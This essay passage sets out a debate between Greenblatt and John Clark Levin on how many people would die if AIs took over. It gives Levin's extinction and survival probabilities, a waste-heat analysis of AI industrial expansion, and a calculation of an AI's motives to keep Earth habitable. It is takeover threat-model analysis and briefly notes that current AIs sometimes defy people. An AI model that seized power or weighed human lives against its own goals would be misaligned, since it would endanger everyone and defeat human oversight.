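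In a response to Greenblatt's notes, John Clark Levin argues that AIs would probably kill either very few people or nearly everyone. If people saw that the oceans were about to boil, they would fight desperately, and would either stop the AI or give it a reason to exterminate them. Armies, hospitals and power grids keep losses low until they fail, and then deaths can rise suddenly. He compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill no one. About half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few fall in between. Billions would die while others survived only if an AI cared enough to keep some people alive but not enough to avoid killing the rest.

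Levin puts the chance that humans go extinct, or survive only as a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions, at 29%. He gives 8% to outcomes in which between 1% and 99% of people die, and 63% to those in which fewer than 1% do. These figures include futures in which AIs don't take over. If they do take over, he expects about 89% of people to die, while Greenblatt expects 50%. Levin also doubts that a rogue AI would calmly weigh people's lives against galaxies, because current AIs that defy people often seem confused or openly malicious. Such an AI might kill everyone even if it lost a great deal by doing so.

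Greenblatt's argument about resistance is stronger for the takeover than for the expansion that follows. By his definition, AIs that have taken over already hold effectively all power. Waste heat would make Earth dangerously hot only after about nine doublings, when industry would use some 500 times as much energy as the world does now. By then, people could do little to resist, and an AI would have little reason to fear them.

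The thresholds support Levin's claim that outcomes in between are unlikely. If the strength of a lone AI's motive is equally likely to fall in any power of ten, there is only about an 11% chance that the AI would provide shelters but not keep Earth habitable. In many of those cases, billions wouldn't die, because the shelters could hold everyone. But under the same assumption, Earth has a 61% chance of staying habitable, which doesn't support Levin's expectation that most people would die.
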